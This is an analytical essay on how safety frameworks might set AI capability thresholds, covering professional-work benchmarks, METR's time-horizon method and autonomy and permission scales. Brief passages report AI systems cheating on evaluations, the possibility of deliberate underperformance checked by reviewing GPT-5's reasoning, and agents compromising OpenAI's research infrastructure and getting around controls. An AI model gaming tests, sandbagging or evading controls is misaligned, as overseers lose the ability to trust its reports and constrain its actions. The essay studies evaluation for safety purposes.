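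The choice of test can change when AI reaches a threshold by more than a year. Suppose a safety framework requires new safeguards once AI "does at least 40% of remote professional work as well as a person". On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 reached that threshold in the autumn of 2025. On the Remote Labor Index, the first model known to reach it was Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and on Epoch's test no model has come close. A developer could defend using any of the three, and could delay the safeguards by choosing a harder test, so the framework has to name the test, the version and the standard for a pass.

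### What a 50% win rate means

A 50% win rate against professionals does not measure the chance that an AI system could replace one of them. Suppose that two systems each do 100 assignments and win half of the comparisons. System A works like a competent professional. All 100 of its results are usable, and the judges' preferences between its work and the human's are a matter of taste. System B does 50 assignments brilliantly and botches the other 50. An employer might hand all of these assignments to System A, but would need someone to check everything System B produced and redo the bad half.

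Patwardhan and colleagues give a formula for the time this takes. If a professional needs *H* minutes to do a task and *R* minutes to review the AI's attempt, the AI needs *M* minutes to make it, and *w* is the win rate, then the expected time per task is:

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

On the published GDPval tasks, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves (*H*) and 109 minutes to review a model's output (*R*). GPT-5 needed about 5 minutes. With a 50% win rate, professionals would have to redo half the tasks, so the expected time per task is 5 + 109 + 202, or 316 minutes, a saving of 22%. Eight professionals could then do the work of ten, but they would still have to review every assignment.

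The AI saves time only if its win rate is above about 28%, because below that, reviewing its work takes more time than its successes save. GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of the time, would have slowed professionals down slightly, even though it worked 327 times as fast as they did. GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, made them about 1.12 times as fast.

These figures are rough. The formula assumes that a professional starts again whenever the AI loses, although much of the losing work was usable. It also leaves out the time people spend reviewing one another's work. Both simplifications make AI look less useful than it is. But the formula also ignores the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which makes AI look more useful than it is. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic.

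An average over many occupations can also hide differences between them. A system with a 50% win rate might match human workers in every occupation, or it might win nearly always in some and almost never in others. In the second case, it could come close to replacing some workers while being of little use to the rest. A role threshold for research engineers therefore needs results for research engineers. Neither the five published tasks per occupation nor the full 30 are enough to settle whether AI can do a particular job.

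### What the tests leave out

The tests exclude much of ordinary employment to make scoring fair and repeatable. GDPval has no tasks that depend on conversation between people, confidential personal data, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten know-how. The Remote Labor Index leaves out teamwork, projects that need discussion with the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Epoch's tasks are closer to a real job, but they also end after a single attempt. None of the three tests measures whether a system would remember what went wrong months earlier, or whether colleagues could rely on it to report a problem before it became expensive.

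Responsibility is also hard to test by sampling tasks. While an agent was copying Ho's article, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the unfinished version, with its garbled footnotes, to more than 10,000 subscribers. Ho was watching and ready to intervene. A test that scores only the finished article leaves out that supervision, which an employer would still have to pay for. Ho expects that once AI can do all three of his tasks, he will move on to other work that it still does badly.

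Mazeika and colleagues reply that AI differs from earlier machines. When calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, those people could retrain for jobs that a calculator could not do. But an AI system that could complete all current remote work, without having been fitted to the test, would probably have general skills that carried over to new jobs as they appeared. They accept that it might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded. Their argument is persuasive for a system that passes nearly everything in a broad, private set of projects. It is much weaker for a system that passes 41%, because the successes may cluster in a few kinds of work. When the test launched, most successes were in audio, images, writing and data retrieval.

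Epoch AI argues that GDPval has failed as an early sign of automation, because models reached parity on it while their economic effects remained muted. Patwardhan and colleagues had expected a delay, since electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and they wanted a measure that did not depend on adoption. But the delay makes their test hard to check, because a small economic effect today could reflect either slow adoption or a score that overstates what AI can do. In AI research, the delay may be short, because the companies that build the systems can use them as soon as they are ready.

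The tests can also understate AI's effect. An employee who misunderstands an assignment can ask questions and usually gets comments on a draft. The models in Epoch's larger test could not ask questions and got no comments. A system that fails most projects alone might complete many more with ten minutes of advice from a person. Its automation rate would not show this, so an evaluator would have to measure uplift too.

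## Building a threshold from tasks

The proposal would halt development once a system succeeds half the time at tasks that take skilled people two months, whether or not the system could hold a job. Anyone building such a threshold has to find tasks that represent the danger, measure how long skilled people take to do them, give the system a fair attempt and set the score at which the developer must act.

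### Tasks, people and a fair attempt

The tasks should be steps that are necessary to cause the harm. Suppose a safety framework is meant to guard against AI that could break into a company and steal its data. An intruder has to find a weakness, get in through it, move around the network and take the data out. Puzzles about finding weaknesses test only the first step, so an AI with a perfect score might still be unable to do the rest. A test on a whole simulated network, like those the UK AI Security Institute runs, covers much more of the attack.

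The evaluator also needs to measure how hard each task is, which METR does by timing skilled people. According to METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one slow worker less influence than an ordinary average would. If two people succeed in two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8) and the ordinary average is five.

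Failed attempts do not count toward this time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, reports that only 286 of 558 attempts on its longer tasks succeeded. People who would have taken longest are probably the most likely to give up, which would make the recorded times too short. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that allowing for failed attempts would raise METR's estimates of AI ability by 28% to 47%.

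The choice of people matters even more. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real programming issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer 27 to 96 minutes. METR recommends thinking of its times as those of a skilled new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project.

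When METR tests a system, it first uses a small development set of tasks to choose the agent software and fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the system six times on each task in a larger set, which is kept separate so that the tuning cannot inflate the score. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the system got the score without doing the task, and they check whether the system had enough computing budget to finish. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

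Elicitation of this kind guards against a score that is too low by accident, but a system could also underperform deliberately. A low score therefore rules out danger only if an evaluator has grounds for trusting it. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning, and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The same review caught many cases of cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading.

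### The time horizon

METR summarizes a system's results on all the tasks as a time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the system has an even chance of completing. To find it, METR plots success against task length and fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The base-2 logarithms count doublings, so going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten to twenty. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. METR gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones, since a system that can make a small crossword can probably make a slightly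 larger one.

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so *b* × (log₂ 16 − log₂ 3) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The two lengths are about 2.42 doublings apart, which gives a *b* of about 0.57. A 40-hour task is 1.32 doublings longer than a 16-hour one, so the chance of completing it is:

*P*(40) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.57 × 1.32)) ≈ 0.32

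The system would fall well short of a threshold that required a 40-hour time horizon at a 50% success rate. But it would still complete about a third of the tasks that take a person a 40-hour working week, which might matter for safety.

METR (2026), in a note on the method's limitations, defines a "time horizon" as the amount of "serial human labor" that AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Many readers have mistaken this for how long a system can work by itself, but systems usually finish much faster than people do. "Serial" means that each step depends on the ones before it. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them all in an hour. Debugging a complicated program can be a long serial task, since each repair may reveal a new fault that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand.

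### Why the 50% and 80% horizons tell different stories

Two systems can have the same 50% horizon but very different success rates on shorter or longer tasks. In the table, System A is the one from the example above. System B also has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, but its 80% horizon is 8 hours instead of 3, which gives it a steeper slope (*b* of about 1.39).

| Human time for the task | System A succeeds | System B succeeds |
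|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% | 99.6% |
| 3 hours | 80% | 97% |
| 8 hours | 64% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% | 14% |
| 160 hours | 13% | 1% |

An employer would prefer System B, which rarely fails at short tasks. B is also much more capable than A when judged by the 80% horizon. But A is about 13 times as likely to complete a month-long project, so A is more dangerous if one success is enough to cause a catastrophe. An 80% threshold therefore suits questions about dependable work, such as whether a company could hand over its research to AI. A lower threshold, perhaps below 50%, is safer for assessing misuse.

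Repeated attempts strengthen this point only somewhat, because their results are far from independent. If they were independent, System A would succeed at least once in five attempts at a 40-hour task 85% of the time. METR looked at GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a persistent attacker would gain from trying again only on the mixed third. A 50% success rate therefore partly reflects which tasks a system can do, and only partly luck.

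The slope is also hard to measure precisely enough to tell a System A from a System B. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared METR's original method, which fits a separate slope for each system, with one that gives all systems the same slope. The shared-slope method predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, close to the ratio for System A. An unusual ratio for one model may be noise, so I would not let a threshold depend on it.

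The formula would put System A's 99% horizon at less than four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. A safety framework that needs 99% reliability will therefore need other evidence.

### From 50 minutes to a working week

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single-step questions that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours. One nine-minute task was to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one was to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times as fast. The other seven were eight-hour problems in machine learning research.

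The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. By the paper's calculation, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031 if the trend continued.

Progress since then has been much faster. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which it added to its results in December 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, added two months later, was about 12 hours. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8.5 to 55 hours.

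METR published new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the technology news outlet The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January data, found growth of about ten times a year, which is the same rate. At this rate, a 40-hour horizon would double twice and reach a working month around the middle of 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the 2025 paper.

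The rate of growth is known better than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with different treatments of the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less stable, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then be 17 hours or 92. When horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, and a framework can allow for that with a margin.

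Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of 228 tasks is for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Nobody can be sure that this holds for month-long tasks, so a framework should not assume that the step in difficulty from 40 hours to 160 is the same size as the step from 10 to 40.

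### When the tasks run out

A test saturates when the best systems pass nearly everything in it. METR replaced its original suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, at the end of January 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on it, and the new figures mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers that winter, already describes the larger suite as "now nearly saturated". When METR added Mythos Preview to its public page in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

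Measuring a horizon depends on finding tasks that the system fails. Suppose a suite has only five tasks longer than 16 hours and a system passes three of them. Its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. With 100 tasks and 60 passes, the range would be roughly 50% to 70%. Cotra, who works at METR, gives much the same explanation for Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and the human times for the long ones are more often guesses. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the human times in the whole suite are expert estimates rather than measurements.

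Longer tasks would help, but evaluators must first time people doing them. Timing two people on each of 50 two-month tasks, the length at which the proposed halt would apply, would take 33,400 hours of skilled work, or about 17 years of one person's time, even if every attempt succeeded. Newer models might be out before the results were in. In practice, a two-month threshold will rest on experts' estimates of how long the tasks would take, and a framework should specify who makes those estimates and how.

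#### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

An easy test can rule out danger but rarely confirm it. If an attack requires writing a certain kind of working program, and a well-elicited system cannot write even a simple one, the system could not carry out the attack alone, so the developer does not need to test anything harder. If the system passes, the developer learns only that it can write simple programs. The attack may also require patience, secrecy and other abilities that the test did not measure.

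Early safety evaluations worked well for this reason. Models failed easy tests, and developers could stop there. Once models began to pass, the tests no longer gave reassurance, but passing wasn't evidence of danger either, so developers had to find harder tests. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the release, infers that the model's 50% horizon probably exceeds 40 hours. This may well be right, but two passes out of three are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. The results show that the model can do some work of this kind, but not that it usually can.

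If we take the confidence interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, at face value, the model has crossed a threshold of 8 hours but not one of 60. The data don't settle whether it has crossed a threshold of 40 hours, so the answer depends on the framework's wording. If the developer must act when the best estimate passes 40 hours, uncertainty favors the developer. If it must act unless the whole interval is below 40 hours, uncertainty counts against it, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests. The stricter rule seems clearly better for severe dangers, although it will cause some false alarms.

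METR's statistics also change sometimes. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its analysis that had affected the published horizons. A framework that cites a time horizon should therefore specify the task suite and its version, the success percentage, the people who set the human times, and which end of the interval it uses.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a score that a computer can assign, unlike much of the work that safety frameworks are meant to guard against. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work or whether resources are limited. They found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both groups, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. Even those tasks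 were scored automatically, though, so they were messy only compared with other benchmark tasks.

Automatic scoring misses some failures. SWE-bench, a widely used test, gives AI systems real faults from open-source software and counts a repair as successful if the program passes automated tests. In a study METR published in March 2026, maintainers of such software reviewed AI repairs that had passed and would have rejected about half, for reasons including poor code quality and ignoring the project's conventions. If a system's repairs pass for 60% of the faults and maintainers would accept half of those repairs, the system produces usable repairs for 30% of the faults.

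How much this matters depends on the threat. An attacker doesn't need code that is tidy or follows conventions, so an automated test may be about the right standard for hacking. In AI research, bad code accumulates and somebody has to maintain it. The same 60% could therefore be a fair measure for hacking but double the true figure for AI research.

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, including ones for self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Growth was similarly exponential in other fields, but the horizons were often very different, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A 40-hour horizon in software is no evidence of a 40-hour horizon in laboratory biology, so the developer would need a separate suite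 of biology tasks.

AI companies' internal records suggest that the gap is wide even in software. If a task counts as a success only when nobody steps in, OpenAI's November data would put its agents' 50% horizon on real work at two or three hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' records with 80% horizons that Naam extrapolates from METR's chart using another index of AI ability. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own work is about 12 minutes.

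I doubt that the real gap is this large. METR confirmed that a person could do every task in its original suite, while real assignments include some that are impossible or that nobody has thought through. If a quarter of a company's assignments are like that, no system can succeed 80% of the time at any length, so even an excellent system will have an 80% horizon close to zero. Naam acknowledges that critics have raised the problem of impossible tasks. People also sometimes step in when the agent would have succeeded without them. But even a fivefold or tenfold gap would be enough to change whether a company had reached a threshold. The companies' own records also at least concern the work that the threshold is about.

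### The streetlight objection

METR's chart has greatly influenced forecasts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) objects that forecasters extend whatever trend is easiest to measure, which it calls "streetlighting". Epoch argues that adjusting a small language model is very different from coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. A rising horizon on the first kind of work may be weak evidence of progress on the second.

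Epoch proposes listing the tasks that make up AI research before deciding how much of that work a benchmark covers. The first version of its list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, with a rating of how far AI has automated each. If a benchmark score rises, the list shows which parts of the job the gain affects. A threshold author could make a similar list of the steps that lead to a harm and find the ones that no test covers.

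The best reply to Epoch is that forecasts from a measured trend can be publicly shown to be wrong. The seven-month doubling time of March 2025 implied a horizon of about 6 hours by November 2026, but the reported figure is about a working week. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and could see that this was much too low once METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 in February. Epoch's ratings can't yet be corrected in this way, because they are Epoch's own judgments, which it describes as "quite subjective". Someone who thought Epoch had overstated how far AI had automated a task would have little evidence to point to.

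But this reply defends the trend only as a measure of what the tasks contain. Success on them may not carry over to the rest of research, because AI companies train models heavily on work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. In a separate study, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on several measures but warned that the acceleration may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. If it doesn't, AI would improve faster on the measured tasks than on the rest of research, and a threshold based on those tasks would give too many early alarms, which matters most if the threshold is binding.

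METR's November results include some of the hard-to-verify work that earlier tests left out. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests are much closer to a research team's work than a programming problem with an answer key is. They are also harder for an outsider to check, because the result depends on what METR's researchers consider useful, and other experts might have found some merit in the same designs.

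## Grading how much a system does without a person

AI systems work alone in METR's tests, so a time horizon doesn't show how closely people supervise the same systems in ordinary use. Autonomy scales grade that supervision directly. Most of them derive from the levels of driving automation that SAE International, an association of engineers, first published in 2014.

At Level 0 a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings. A Level 1 car either steers or controls its speed. A Level 2 car does both, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At Level 3 the car monitors the road itself in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver must take over when it signals. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over as long as it stays within the conditions it was designed for. Driverless taxis that serve only part of a city are the usual example. A Level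 5 car could drive anywhere that a human driver could.

These levels describe how the car and the driver divide the work, so a driverless taxi that drives badly is still at Level 4. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, without having to measure anything. It can therefore choose a level partly because of the rules that apply to it.

Driving is fairly easy to grade because it is a single activity with a few known parts. An AI agent may both write code and plan a conference, with much closer supervision for one than for the other. The driving levels also distinguish a car that needs no driver in some places from one that needs no driver anywhere. Scales for AI agents usually omit this distinction, even though an agent may be safe to leave alone with a spreadsheet but not with a bank account.

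### Roles for the AI and roles for the user

Morris and colleagues cited the driving levels as a model for their grid of AGI levels. They also made a separate autonomy scale, which gives the AI a role at each level. As a tool, the AI does small chores, such as checking grammar, within a task that a person controls. As a consultant, it does more substantial work, such as summarizing a set of documents, but only when a person asks. As a collaborator, it shares the work and the choice of goals equally with a person. As an expert, it leads while a person gives guidance or does parts of the task. As an agent, it works with full autonomy. The scale also pairs each level with risks, from loss of human skills when AI is a tool to concentration of power when it is an agent.

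In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead name their five levels after the user's role. They define autonomy as how far an agent's developers have designed it to work without its user's involvement. To show what changes between levels, they keep the agent's model, tools and computer the same and ask it at each level to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

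At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarizes reports on request, and offers to complete lines of code while the user charts a dataset. It doesn't act on its suggestions without the user's approval.

At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, assigning the reading to the agent and keeping the hypotheses and data analysis. They work in parallel and put their findings in a shared document. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent reports the problem and the user decides to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's work at any time, for example if the agent starts inventing references.

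At Level 3, the user becomes a consultant and may no longer be able to take control or edit the agent's work directly. For example, if the user wants the data analysis to wait until the research questions are ready, they tell the agent, and it rewrites its plan. The agent asks the user which areas of the literature deserve a closer look and checks its references with them. The user can still pause the agent and ask it to redo a step.

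At Level 4 the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan but doesn't ask for comments, and it chooses the datasets itself. It contacts the user only when it can't get past an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs consent for a consequential action. Before writing the report, a Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants it to look like, whereas a Level 4 agent has already chosen a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks the user to approve it.

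At Level 5 the user is only an observer. The agent works around obstacles on its own, analyzes the data, rewrites its draft several times and delivers a finished report with charts. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise direct it.

| Level | Driving | Role of the AI (Morris and colleagues) | Role of the user (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
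| 0 | Person drives | No AI | No such level |
| 1 | Car steers or controls speed | Tool | Operator |
| 2 | Car does both, driver watches | Consultant | Collaborator |
| 3 | Car drives in set conditions, driver on call | Collaborator | Consultant |
| 4 | Car drives in set conditions, no driver needed | Expert | Approver |
| 5 | Car drives anywhere | Agent | Observer |

The two scales use the same level numbers with different meanings. "Consultant" refers to the AI at Level 2 of one scale and to the user at Level 3 of the other. Product names add to the confusion, since Feng and colleagues place an OpenAI agent called Operator at Level 2, where the user is a collaborator. A threshold set at "Level 3 autonomy" therefore means little without the name of the scale.

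Another problem for safety is that a "user" in this scheme can be an AI agent. Suppose a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a medical agent. The chatbot is then the medical agent's user. If the chatbot approves each of the medical agent's decisions, the medical agent could be at Level 4 or below even though no person sees those decisions. This definition is useful to engineers who build groups of agents, because a group of only Level 1 agents would wait forever for instructions. However, a safety threshold should count only people as users.

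An agent can have a high level of autonomy without being able to do much harm. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but has only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. One that can browse the web, run programs and send messages has more agency, even if it often stops to ask for advice.

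### Whether autonomy is a choice or an ability

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its ability. A capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak agent can have a lot of autonomy if it does a simple job unattended. They object that earlier scales, including the one by Morris and colleagues, associate powerful abilities with higher levels of autonomy, although such abilities can make agents more useful at every level.

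The two sides agree that a capable system can be used at a low level of autonomy. Morris and colleagues think that greater ability makes higher levels possible, but they leave people to decide whether to use them. They point out that even when fully self-driving cars exist, some people will have reasons to drive themselves, such as teaching a learner. The two sides still disagree about whether each level requires a minimum level of ability. Feng and colleagues' example shows that a developer can hold a capable agent back, but it can't settle this disagreement because the agent's model was supposedly good enough to do the whole job. A developer who removed every approval step from a weak agent would get one that worked alone and often failed.

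Whether autonomy rises with ability or is a design choice affects what a threshold can detect. If it rises with ability, tests of ability give some warning of it. If it is a design choice, a company can move a system across an autonomy threshold, in either direction, by changing a setting. Feng and colleagues criticize safety frameworks that test only whether an agent can complete a dangerous task by itself, such as earning its own revenue. An agent that does this alone would cross the threshold, and one that needs a single click of approval would not, although the danger is almost the same.

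Records of real use rarely show which of the two explanations applies. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI examined. Some may have rescued a stuck agent, while others may have just preferred to check expensive work as it went along. Only a rescue is evidence that the agent couldn't have finished alone.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen pass mark, the tester repeats the tasks with approvals, then with advice, and then with increasingly close human involvement until the agent passes. The agent's autonomy level depends on the least help it needs to pass.

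Suppose the pass mark is 80%. Agent X completes 60% of the tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice, so it is at Level 3. Agent Y is more capable, but its developer has made it wait for approval before it spends money. It completes only 40% alone because it stalls, but 95% with approvals, so it is at Level 4. Agent X is at the lower level because it is less capable, but its owner could still leave it to run unwatched. Agent Y's developer could raise it to Level 5 by removing the approval step. If the pass mark were 55%, Agent X would be at Level 5 and Agent Y still at Level 4.

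The test therefore mixes the two things that Feng and colleagues want to keep separate. This matters for their other proposal, that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent works at a particular level and no higher. The outside body would mainly need to know whether the agent reliably stops when it should, however well it does the work.

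Each certificate would apply only to a particular set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew it after adding a tool that could alter a database. This partly restores the set conditions that the driving levels include and other AI scales leave out.

### Grading ability and permission apart

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that gives each AI system two grades. They object to scales modeled on those for self-driving cars because a single scale tends to combine what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. Organizations already separate the two for their staff, so an engineer may be fully able to approve a repair and still need a manager's signature.

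| Level | Permission: what the system may do | Ability: what the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out one small task when a person calls it | Recognize patterns or return a result when called |
| 2 | Give advice, while people take every action | Reason well enough to help people decide |
| 3 | Carry out a series of steps under supervision | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person has defined |
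| 4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | Make and carry out decisions under policies that people set in advance | Run a whole operation, monitoring it and adapting |

The permission levels run from A1 to A5 and the ability levels from C1 to C5. At A3 a person must approve the system's actions unless the company can reverse them or limit the damage. A4 allows actions that nobody can undo, so people have to anticipate mistakes when they set the goal and the limits. To help staff remember the levels, the company gives them nicknames similar to the car industry's, such as "hands on" for A1, "eyes on" for A3 and "mind off" for A5.

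Assessors first grade a system's ability, which sets an upper limit on its permission. They then check whether the risk is acceptable at that level and, if it isn't, lower the permission until it is. If even A1 is too risky, the company has to redesign the system before using it.

One of ExxonMobil's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent passes each request to specialized agents, which find the gap, work out its cause and start a job to fill it. Each specialized agent is at C3, but together they can pursue a goal such as "find and fix data gaps", which puts the whole system at C4. A developer that tested only the components would have reported a lower level. A bad repair could corrupt other data that depends on it, so the company runs the system at A3, and a person approves consequential actions and can reverse them.

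A second system advises engineers in oil and gas fields, who have to review about 20,000 written reports a year. Its ability is graded C3, but the company allows it only to give advice (A2). Nobody can easily check its conclusions against an independent record, and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

If the company grades ability and permission separately, it can change what a system is allowed to do without changing its ability grade. For example, it could limit the data-repair system to advice tomorrow and allow supervised action again next month, and the system's ability grade would stay at C4. On a single scale, the system's grade would fall and then rise, and a reader might think the system had become less capable.

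The upper limit on permission is harder to defend. A spam filter only recognizes patterns, so it would be at C1 and could act only when a person called it. Yet spam filters sort millions of messages unattended and do little harm. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a narrow scope, which seems to conflict with the limit. It is also unclear whether two assessors would grade a system the same way, a question they leave to future work. They refer readers who want finer distinctions to a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT, which set out ten ways for a person and a computer to share control of an undersea vehicle.

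A safety framework uses the two grades for different purposes. A threshold for dangerous abilities should not depend on permissions, because someone who stole a model's weights could run it without any of the developer's restrictions. A rule for the developer's own use of a system has to take permissions into account, since a highly capable model that only gives advice needs different controls from one that is allowed to start a training run.

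Permissions limit an agent only as well as the controls that enforce them. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with much tighter restrictions. As agents get better at finding ways around controls, a low permission level becomes weaker evidence of what they will do.

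### Rating AI research task by task

Even with two grades, an agent that does many kinds of work gets one level for all of it. Epoch AI avoids this by rating tasks instead of systems. Its list of AI research tasks, published in June 2026, covers six phases of the work: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and other jobs, analyzing results, and communicating them.

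The tasks have to be narrow for the ratings to be informative. The O*NET database of occupations lists "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software" as a task for computer research scientists, which could describe nearly everything they do. Epoch AI instead divided the running phase into monitoring runs, operating hardware and keeping models available to users, and listed specific tasks under each. It split any task whose parts AI might automate at very different times. It also tried to separate tasks that need judgment, such as choosing whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will do them well.

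Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5, its automation level.

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The same work as before |
| 2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Most of the work, and a review of everything |
| 3, "collaborates" | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and fit the pieces together |
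| 4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, "autonomous" | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Monitoring a training run shows how the levels differ. At level 2, AI might draw charts that help an engineer notice a fault sooner. At level 3, it might investigate the fault and write a repair while the engineer decides what to try next. At level 4, the engineer might ask it to keep the run healthy overnight, then review what it did and approve any major change. At level 5, it would do all this with almost nobody involved. The move from level 3 to level 4 is especially important for safety because AI starts making most of the decisions within the task.

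The automation rating describes how people currently do the work, which can differ from what the AI is able or allowed to do. If a company's agents could choose experiments well but its researchers enjoyed doing that themselves, the task would have a low rating even if no rule prohibited using AI. A low rating is therefore weak evidence that AI can't do a task. A high rating is better evidence of ability because someone is relying on the AI, though people sometimes rely on systems that do poor work.

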